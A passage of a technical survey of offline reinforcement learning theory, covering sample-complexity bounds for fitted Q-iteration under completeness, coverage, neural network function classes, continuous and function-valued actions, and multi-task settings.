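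In a problem with H steps, adding one function at step h may require adding an approximation of its backup at step h − 1, then of that function's backup at step h − 2, and so on to the first step. Duan and colleagues give this as the reason for using a separate helper class, which has to represent backups of F but doesn't need to represent backups of its own members.

For finite classes in discounted problems, completeness is a stronger condition than containing Q*. If F is complete, repeatedly applying the Bellman backup to any f in F produces only functions in F. Each application multiplies the largest gap to Q* by at most γ, so no function repeats until the sequence reaches Q*. Since F is finite, the sequence must reach Q*, and F therefore contains it.

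In a linear MDP, linear functions of the features are complete by construction. Uehara and colleagues note that smooth rewards and transition densities make suitable balls of smooth functions complete for a fixed policy. Outside such cases, completeness is hard to verify because the backups depend on the unknown dynamics.

### Coverage and realizability

Chen and Jiang asked whether the two standard assumptions, coverage and completeness, are necessary. They proved that coverage is necessary in general, because without restrictions on the dynamics no algorithm can learn from a polynomial number of samples, even if the data come from the most favourable distribution.

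A binary tree makes this plausible. Suppose an agent makes 20 binary choices, and one of the 1,048,576 resulting paths gives a reward of 1. For each step h, let F_h contain, for each state and action, the function that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. These classes are complete, and their entropy is at most 13.9. But any data distribution gives some path a probability of at most 1/1,048,576, so C is at least 1,048,576. If the rewarded path is chosen uniformly at random, 10,000 rows from the last step include it with probability below 1%.

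Bounding the largest ratio of probabilities is still a stricter condition than the theorems need. Duan and colleagues observe that the coefficient in the lemma bounding policy loss by Bellman error only has to bound how much larger the errors f_h − Tf_{h+1} can be under the optimal policy and the greedy policies than under the data. If a lamp never appears in one of its colours in the data, the ratio is infinite, but the lamp does not affect the errors if neither f nor its backup depends on it. For complete linear classes with feature vectors of length at most 1, C can be replaced by 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data. This coefficient is at least d because the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, but it can be finite where the ratio of probabilities is infinite.

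Chen and Jiang conjectured but could not prove that, without completeness, coverage and realizability (the assumption that F contains Q*) are not enough for learning from a polynomial number of samples. They showed that two general ways of proving this must fail. They also proved that a model-based method needs only a class that contains the true dynamics, so if the conjecture held, fitting models would have an advantage over fitting value functions.

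Duan and colleagues recount that Xie and Jiang then found an algorithm that needs only realizability, but with a stronger coverage assumption and a slower rate. For each pair of candidates f₁ and f₂, it groups all state-action pairs on which both functions take nearly the same values. With 20 levels for each function, there are at most 400 groups, however many states there are. If one of the two is Q*, then Q* is nearly constant on each group. Averaging within groups is an averager in Gordon's sense, so backups on the groups have a unique limit close to Q*, and the algorithm can test which candidate agrees with that limit. But the grouped problem is a modified MDP whose policies may visit states with probabilities that no policy produces in the real one, so bounding the ratio for real policies is not enough.

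According to *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025), Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu proved in 2021 that realizability and the standard concentrability assumption are insufficient for efficient learning, and even for estimating the value of a fixed policy. Some further assumption is necessary in the worst case, but it need not be completeness. Xie and Jiang's algorithm relies on an extra assumption about the data, and Uehara and colleagues make one about the weights.

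### Weights in place of completeness

van der Laan and Kallus keep fitted iteration and change only the weights in its regression. They study the evaluation of a fixed policy π, where the backup is linear and has no maximum. Their starting point is the mismatch of norms behind the divergence of the two-state example. The backup need not shrink average distances under the data distribution, but it does shrink suitable averages over the states that π itself visits.

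They therefore weight each row by the ratio of a discounted occupancy d_β to the data distribution. The occupancy starts from the states in the data, lets π choose the actions, and discounts later steps by β instead of γ. It satisfies

d_β = (1−β) · (starting distribution) + β · (distribution one step after d_β)

Hence the distribution one step after d_β is at most d_β/β. If g is the difference between two value functions, the mean square of its expected next value is at most 1/β times the mean square of g, with both taken under d_β, so one backup multiplies the root mean square of the difference by at most γ/√β. If F is closed and convex, least-squares projection onto F under d_β does not increase the root-mean-square distance between two functions, so each round is a contraction whenever β > γ². With β = γ, the contraction factor is √γ.

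In the two-state example with uniform data and γ = β = 0.9, the first state has an occupancy of only 0.05, because π leaves it after one step and never returns. Rows from the first state get weight 0.1 and rows from the second get 1.9. Weighting reduces the factor per round from 1.08 to 0.91, so the iteration converges to zero even though the class is not complete.

If F does not contain the true function, the limit's distance from the true function in the norm of d_β is at most 1/(1 − γ/√β) times that of the best function in F. This multiplier is about 200 at β = γ = 0.99. A larger β lowers the multiplier, but the weights then depend on behaviour further into the future and may vary more.

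In practice the agent has to estimate the weights. If F is complete, errors in the weights do not affect the result in the limit of infinite data, because the regression can reproduce the backup exactly under any positive weights. If F is not complete, the effect of the errors depends on the part of the backup that F cannot represent. When F contains the true value function, this part vanishes near the solution, so the errors have only a higher-order effect. In the two-state example, the first state's correct share of the total weight is 0.05, but at γ = 0.9 the iteration converges as long as that share is below a third.

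The method therefore assumes that the data cover d_β, that F is convex and contains the value function, and that a second class contains the ratio. van der Laan and Kallus estimate the ratio with a separate fitted iteration and need no critic class. Uehara and colleagues obtain only the policy's value from similar assumptions, while this method recovers both the value function and the ratio. Convexity excludes ordinary fixed-width neural networks, although growing networks can approximate the smooth convex classes that the theory covers.

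The argument does not extend directly to finding the best policy. Because the backup takes a maximum, the greedy policy changes from round to round, so there is no single occupancy to weight by.

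## Neural networks, continuous actions and data that depend on the learner, 2007–2026

Most of the guarantees so far concern linear functions or function classes described only by their entropy, small finite sets of actions, and data that the learner did not collect. Deep reinforcement learning instead fits neural networks, may have to choose among infinitely many actions, as in robot control, and often gathers data with the policy it is still improving.

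### Covering a neural network

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and replaces negative entries with zero, except the last layer, which only multiplies. Suppose the network's input entries are at most X in absolute value, and the absolute weights entering any unit of layer j sum to at most B_j. Layer j then multiplies the largest absolute entry, and the largest entrywise difference between two inputs, by at most B_j. If the weights entering each unit of one layer change by amounts whose absolute values sum to at most t, the output changes by at most t·X times the product of the other layers' B_j, for every such input.

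Networks with similar weights are therefore close at every point, and the volume bound for a ball turns a cover of the weights into a cover of the functions in the largest-gap distance. Take p weights, J layers, m_j units in layer j, m₀ inputs, and a bound B ≥ X·B₁⋯B_J on the values. Haußmann and colleagues then obtain

log N(B/n) ≤ p · log(1 + 2n · √(Σ m_j B_j²) · √(Σ m_{j−1}/B_j²))

which is of order p log n. A network with 23 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output has 71,680 weights. If every layer has the same B_j, the B_j cancel, and at n = 1 million the bound on the entropy is 1.5 million, more than the number of samples.

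An alternative bound ignores the number of weights. A unit in layer j outputs at most B_j times a signed average of the units below it, and an average cannot match random signs better than the best unit in it. The contraction lemma handles the ReLU step, with a factor of 2 for the signs. For independent samples this gives

R(F) ≤ 2^(J−1) · B₁⋯B_J · X · √(2 log(2m₀)/n)

The bound does not depend on the width of the layers. For the example network it is 11/√n times the range X·B₁⋯B_J. Without localisation, it gives a squared error of order n^(−1/2), which, with constants dropped, is smaller than p log n/n until n reaches about 40 billion. However, the bound grows quickly with depth. Each further layer multiplies it by 2B_j, so five more layers with B_j = 2 raise it about a thousandfold. Haußmann and colleagues prove a width-free bound for adaptively collected data too, with extra logarithms.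 The error of a round of fitted Q-iteration then falls as n^(−1/4).

### ReLU networks and smooth targets

The best network size depends on how smooth the target is. With p weights, a ReLU network can approximate a function with α orders of smoothness in d dimensions to a squared error of about p^(−2α/d). Estimating the weights from n samples adds about p/n. The two errors balance at p = n^(d/(2α+d)), where the squared error is n^(−2α/(2α+d)), the localised rate given above for smoothness classes. With 23 dimensions, two orders of smoothness and a million samples, this gives about 130,000 weights and a squared error of 0.13 before constants.

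*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended this rate to fitted Q-iteration, using a separate batch of data for each round and assuming that the backup of every network in the class is smooth in the classical sense. *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reused one data set in all rounds. It also assumed only that the backups lie in a Besov space, which measures smoothness on average, so they may have jumps or kinks in places. For example, shifting a step function by t changes its value only on a stretch of length t, so the average change is of order t despite the jump.

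Nguyen-Tang and colleagues point out that a 2019 analysis by Le and co-workers reused data but ignored the dependence this creates between the targets and the data. Analyses based on the neural tangent kernel, which treat a very wide network as nearly linear in its weights, needed a width of order n^10. The analysis by Nguyen-Tang and colleagues needs a width of order n^(2/5), which is about 40 for n = 10,000 samples.

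Their comparison of the two results, with H = 1/(1−γ) and a coverage coefficient κ, gives these sample sizes for a loss of ε:

| Result | Data | Samples, up to logarithms and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and co-workers | fresh in each round | κ^(2+d/α) · H^(5+2d/α) · ε^(−2−d/α) |
| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues | reused | κ^(1+d/α) · H^(4+4d/α) · ε^(−2−2d/α) |

The thesis *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which contains the second result, calls that result an improvement because the first bound grows with the number of rounds K, which can be arbitrarily large in practice. In theory, K only has to grow like H·log(1/ε), and the first bound already includes that factor. For d/α = 2, H = 10, κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about 3,000 times smaller than the second, even with the first bound's extra logarithm. The second is smaller only for very smooth problems or very poor coverage.

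The extra d/α in the second exponent is probably an artefact of the proof. Making a localised bound uniform over all pairs of fit and target should only about double the entropy, as with reused samples in fitted value iteration.

*Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) applies the same balance between network size and data to problems whose stages repeat in a cycle. Each stage has its own dimension and Besov smoothness, so each gets a network sized for its smoothness and sample.

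### Maximising over infinitely many actions

Antos, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, show how fitted Q-iteration can fail if nothing limits the complexity of its targets. In their example, N points are drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and labelled with a square wave of values ±1, whose phase is random and whose frequency is a random whole number greater than N. The labels contain no noise, yet no method can learn the wave from N points, however large N is.

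Antos and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, a class of value functions with finite pseudo-dimension can have maxima over actions that no method can learn. In a simple example, the states are the whole numbers and each finite set S of states has its own action a_S in [0, 1]. Let Q_S(s, a) be 1 if s is in S and a = a_S, and 0 otherwise. No two of these functions equal 1 at the same state-action pair, so the class has pseudo-dimension 1. But the maximum of Q_S over actions is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, so the maxima fit every pattern of zeros and ones on any finite set of states.

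Their remedy is to choose the policy from a limited class Π instead of maximising separately in every state. After each regression the algorithm picks the policy in Π with the highest average fitted value over the states in the data. The next targets then use that policy's actions, and the complexities of F and Π together limit the complexity of the targets. For one β-mixing path of N steps, generated by a behaviour policy whose action density is bounded below, the loss of the final policy is of order

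(approximation errors + N^(−1/4))^(1/(d_A+1)) + γ^K

up to logarithms, where d_A is the number of action dimensions.

The root appears because a small average error over actions still allows a larger error at a single action. Suppose the error is Lipschitz in the action, with constant 1, and has a peak of height h. It must stay above h/2 within a distance h/2 of the peak, so its average over actions is at least of order h^(d_A+1). An average error of size η therefore allows a peak of order η^(1/(d_A+1)). With six action dimensions the rate is N^(−1/28), and halving the loss takes about 270 million times as much data. The approximation errors are under the same root, so if they total 0.01, they contribute about 0.5.

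### A target that the past has fixed

Antos and colleagues still assume a fixed behaviour policy and a mixing path. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir let the behaviour policy change between rounds, for instance to the greedy action plus noise. In each round the agent collects n new transitions in a way that may depend on all earlier data. Given the past, Q_k is fixed, so the label r + γ · max Q_k(s′, a′) has mean TQ_k(s, a). The label's deviation from this mean is martingale noise, as in the analyses of single trajectories.

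A first bound uses sequential Rademacher complexity to control the largest gap, over the whole class, between the average squared loss and its conditional mean. Like the earlier bounds without localisation, it cannot give an error below order n^(−1/4).

A cover in the largest-gap distance localises the bound. According to the paper's disclosure, the language model Claude proposed and proved this result, and the authors verified it. The proof, given here for exact least squares, has five steps.

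1. Before the round, choose a cover of F at scale B/n. For each member f, the function g = f − TQ_k is fixed, while the noise ξ_i in the i-th label has mean zero given the past.
2. For one such g, an exponential martingale gives, with probability at least 1 − e^(−u), Σ ξ_i g(s_i, a_i) ≤ ⅛ Σ g(s_i, a_i)² + 4M²u, where M = Rmax + γB bounds the labels.
3. Apply the union bound to the members of the cover and the K rounds, which makes u equal to log N(B/n) + log(6K/δ).
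4. Insert this into the basic inequality of least squares. The sum of squares in step 2 moves to the left side, so each candidate's noise competes only with its own distance from the target.
5. Since g² is bounded and never negative, a second martingale bound shows that its average over the visited pairs cannot be much smaller than the average of its conditional means.

Let e_k = Q_{k+1} − TQ_k be the residual of round k, and take B = Vmax. With probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds,

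‖e_k‖ ≤ 3 · (approximation error) + 20Vmax · √( [log N(B/n) + log(6K/δ)] / n )

For networks of fixed shape, the residual falls as √(p log n/n). The proof uses a single cover without chaining. If the entropy grows like ε^(−q), the residual falls only as n^(−1/(2(1+q))). For q = 1 that is n^(−1/4), while localised regression on independent data reaches n^(−1/3). Haußmann and colleagues expect offset complexities to close this gap.

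The theorem needs neither mixing nor hypercontractivity, the condition that Ziemann and Tu impose, because its norm averages over the distribution of each state-action pair given everything before it. On a single unbroken trajectory, the past already determines the current state, so that distribution covers only the states the agent has visited. Dependent data therefore still causes difficulty, in the form of poor coverage.

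### Covering one action out of infinitely many

Bounding the policy's loss requires a bound on the residual at the actions that greedy policies choose. A greedy policy puts all its probability on one action per state, but Gaussian exploration gives any single action probability zero. The ratio of these probabilities is infinite, so the usual concentrability coefficients are infinite too.

Haußmann and colleagues therefore average the residual over a window of radius σ around the greedy action. Only the proof uses this smoothing; the algorithm does not change. If the residual has Lipschitz constant L in the action, its value at the greedy action exceeds its window average by at most Lσ. For uniform data on the unit cube, the window has probability at least σ^(d_A), so the coverage ratio is at most σ^(−d_A). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a root-mean-square residual of size a gives an error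 at the greedy actions of at most

σ^(−d_A/2) · a + Lσ

The best window balances the two terms and gives an error bound of 2 · L^(d_A/(d_A+2)) · a^(2/(d_A+2)). For L = 1, a root-mean-square residual of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.02 with one action dimension and 0.36 with six. A pyramid-shaped residual comes within a constant factor of this bound, so no argument that uses only the root-mean-square residual and the Lipschitz constant can improve it by more than a constant factor.

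The coverage ratio is finite for every greedy policy if the data density over states and actions is bounded below by a positive constant and the transition densities are bounded above. Restarting a simulator from random states and mixing in random actions satisfies the first condition. A single trajectory also satisfies it if the agent uses only every second transition and a random action can lead from any state to every region of the state space.

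If the residual has smoothness 2, meaning that its slope in the action also changes at a bounded rate, averaging weights, some of them negative, can be chosen to reproduce every linear function exactly. The averaging error then comes only from curvature and is of order σ². For smoothness β up to 2, the loss falls as N^(−β/(d_A+2β)), where N = nK is the total number of transitions.

Deterministic dynamics violate the second condition, because the next state has no density. Smoothing over states as well as actions fixes this, but it adds the number of state dimensions d_S to the exponent and requires the class to be Lipschitz in the state. When the dynamics push nearby states apart, Q* may not be Lipschitz, and the approximation error of such a class need not vanish.

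### The data needed to halve the loss

HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot common in benchmarks, has 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions. The table evaluates each rate at these dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The rates of Haußmann and colleagues assume Bellman completeness and entropy that grows only polylogarithmically.

| Setting | Loss after N transitions | Data needed to halve the loss |
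|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Smoothness 2 in the action | N^(−2/(d_A+4)) | 32 times |
| Lipschitz in the action | N^(−1/(d_A+2)) | 256 times |
| Deterministic dynamics, restarts | N^(−1/(d_S+d_A+2)) | about 3 × 10⁷ times |
| Policy search of Antos and colleagues | N^(−1/(4(d_A+1))) | about 3 × 10⁸ times |

The rates in the second to fourth rows have matching lower bounds. Suppose the environment has one state and every action gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, except in one small region of the action space, where a bump raises the probability slightly. With Lipschitz constant 1 and six action dimensions, a bump of height and radius 0.1 could be in any of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Checking each cell for the bump takes about 100 samples, so the search takes about 1.6 million. A bump half as high and half as wide could be in any of a million cells, each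 of which needs 400 samples. The search then takes 400 million samples, 256 times as many, however the agent chooses its actions.

The lower bound for deterministic dynamics is narrower, because it covers only learners that draw their states from bounded densities, as with restarts. In the example behind it, every transition leads to the centre of the state space, so an agent that followed its trajectory would reach the important state after one step and avoid the dependence on d_S. The figure of 3 × 10⁷ therefore applies to learning from restart data, not to every way of learning a deterministic system.

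Both lower bounds use finite complete classes that grow with N, and Haußmann and colleagues leave open whether the same exponents can hold for a single fixed class. The upper bounds also depend more strongly on the horizon, with a factor of 1/(1−γ)² and further powers that enter through the range, whereas the lower bounds contain only 1/(1−γ).

With a restricted function class, the convergence rate need not worsen as the action dimension grows. A quadratic function on [0, 1] never exceeds three times its root mean square, so a quadratic error that is small on average is small everywhere. When all residuals satisfy a bound of this kind, the loss falls as N^(−1/2) for any number of action dimensions. Complete linear classes can achieve this rate even on a single unbroken trajectory, provided the features in the data vary in every direction.

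The theorems require fresh batches, so they don't cover replay, which SAC, TD3 and other widely used algorithms for continuous control rely on. With replay, the stored next states have already influenced Q_k, so the mean of the labels given Q_k is no longer the backup of Q_k, and the first step of the proof fails. The theorems also assume that the maximum over actions is computed exactly. They require an exploration rate that never falls to zero, so an agent that follows the theory keeps losing reward at a constant rate while it learns.

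### Actions that are functions

An action can be a whole function, such as the map of radiation intensity in a cancer treatment or a robot's path through space. Smoothing over a window fails here because the probability that a random function lands within a small distance σ of a given one can shrink faster than any power of σ. Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, measure coverage through the value functions instead. The data need only distinguish between the value functions that the algorithm might fit, though the chosen actions must also be smooth.

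In their two-state example, the value function is linear in the action. The logged actions are random sums of basis functions φ_j with coefficients that shrink like j^(−9/4), while the policies choose actions whose coefficients shrink at least as fast as j^(−2). A unit error in the value function along φ_j therefore has size about j^(−9/4) on the data but up to about j^(−2) at the policy's actions. The ratio j^(1/4) is unbounded, so no fixed multiple of the error on the data bounds the error at the policy's actions. However, j^(−2) is the 8/9 power of j^(−9/4), so a small error on the data still implies a small error at the policy's actions.

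The loss relative to the best policy in a fixed smooth class is of order n^(−2/9) for n logged transitions, even though every action those policies choose lies a positive distance from all logged actions. Halving the loss takes about 23 times as much data, compared with 256 times for the Lipschitz case with six action dimensions. The data requirement grows more slowly here, despite the actions having infinitely many dimensions, because the value functions are much simpler. The guarantee extends to kernel methods and to networks that take functions as inputs, under coverage conditions specific to each.

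### Policies that sample, and flow models

A policy that draws actions at random from a density avoids the infinite ratio. *Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies that choose action a with density proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is a temperature. The sampler starts from a random action and repeatedly takes a small step uphill on the fitted Q, adds noise, and reflects off the edges of the action space. The fitted Q must therefore have accurate slopes as well as accurate values. The training loss penalises the fitted Q's high-order derivatives with respect to the action, which requires no extra transitions.

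For β orders of smoothness in d = d_S + d_A dimensions, the squared error of the values falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)) and that of the slopes as n^(−2(β−1)/(2β+d)), for n samples per round. Lowering τ brings the policy closer to the greedy one but makes it more sensitive to errors, and the density of the policy can grow like τ^(−d_A) even when Q has a single peak in the action. If Q is strongly concave in the action, the best temperature gives a loss of order

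n^(−2β/((2β+d)(d_A+2)))

or a similar rate based on the slopes, whichever is smaller. For β = 3 and the dimensions of HalfCheetah, halving the loss takes about 4 × 10¹¹ times as much data. When Q has several peaks, the loss still goes to zero if the temperature falls slowly enough, but in the worst case the number of sampling steps grows faster than any power of n.

Flow models, which turn random noise into samples from a complicated distribution through a learned differential equation, are a popular way to represent policies with several good actions. *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses them to model the environment. It learns the distributions of rewards and next states from logged data, then fits a value function by minimising the Bellman error under the learned model. Because the model can generate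 many next states for each state-action pair, the double-sampling problem does not arise, and the theorem does not assume completeness.

Its value-fitting stage converges at the rate n^(−2β/(d+2β)) in squared Bellman error, where β is the smoothness that Q* inherits from the rewards and transitions. The errors of the flow models add to this and are measured in total variation distance, which is too strict for nearly deterministic dynamics, as in the example of the ball. Bounding the policy's loss needs a further coverage argument, because the rate applies only to the Bellman error.

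### Several tasks at once

An agent may have logs from T related tasks whose optimal value functions are linear in the same unknown features. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, analyse fitted Q-iteration that learns the features from all tasks together and a separate set of weights for each. With n samples per task, a finite class Φ of features and a finite class Ψ of weights, their bound on the average squared error at each step is of order

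√( [log|Φ| + T·log|Ψ| + log(H/δ)] / (nT) )

They describe this as a rate of 1/√(nT), but only the shared part improves with T. The term for the weights is log|Ψ|/n, whatever the number of tasks. If log|Φ| = 1,000, log|Ψ| = 10 and n = 10,000, going from one task to a hundred lowers the bound by a factor of 7, and any number of further tasks lowers it by at most another factor of 1.4. Their bound for the whole horizon, as printed, contains the number of functions, |Φ||Ψ|^T, where it should contain the logarithm of that number.

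The proof also sets the loss of the best candidate to zero, although random rewards and next states leave every candidate with some loss. Subtracting the best candidate's loss fixes the proof only if the class contains the Bellman backup of the function fitted at the next step. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj assume only that the class contains the optimal functions.

A new task that shares the features requires learning only the weights, and for linear weights the complexity term is of order 1/√n. The bound also includes the error from the reused features.

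### Bounds beside measured errors

The experiments in these papers mostly test whether the error scales as predicted, or compare the returns of algorithms. Haußmann and colleagues simulated the problems with one hidden bump and reproduced the predicted exponent for the regression step. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj built synthetic tasks that satisfy their assumptions. The error fell as they added tasks or samples and grew polynomially with the horizon, but they present these runs only as checks of the trend.

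Comparisons on benchmark problems are less direct. Huang and colleagues found that on six logged control data sets a neural network predicted values better on average than a linear model, but whether it beat a quadratic model depended on the data set. The quadratic model's good results fit the theory, in which simple dependence on the action removes the added difficulty of many action dimensions. In a pendulum task, Lin and colleagues found that policies with function-valued actions did better than policies that held each action constant. Cheng and colleagues report returns on HalfCheetah that are competitive with those of three established algorithms.

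These comparisons do not show how far a bound lies above a trained network's error, but the localised bound gives an idea of the gap. For the network with 71,680 weights, it falls below the trivial limit of 2Vmax on the residual only after about 190 million transitions per round. The HalfCheetah data sets in D4RL hold at most about two million transitions, yet offline algorithms learn useful controllers from them.

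The bound on the policy's loss needs even more data to become informative. Even with finitely many actions, a coverage factor of 1 and γ = 0.99, it drops below Vmax only after about 3 × 10¹⁸ transitions per round. The required sample size grows with the square of the multiplier 4/(1−γ)², which is 40,000 here and so contributes a factor of 1.6 × 10⁹.
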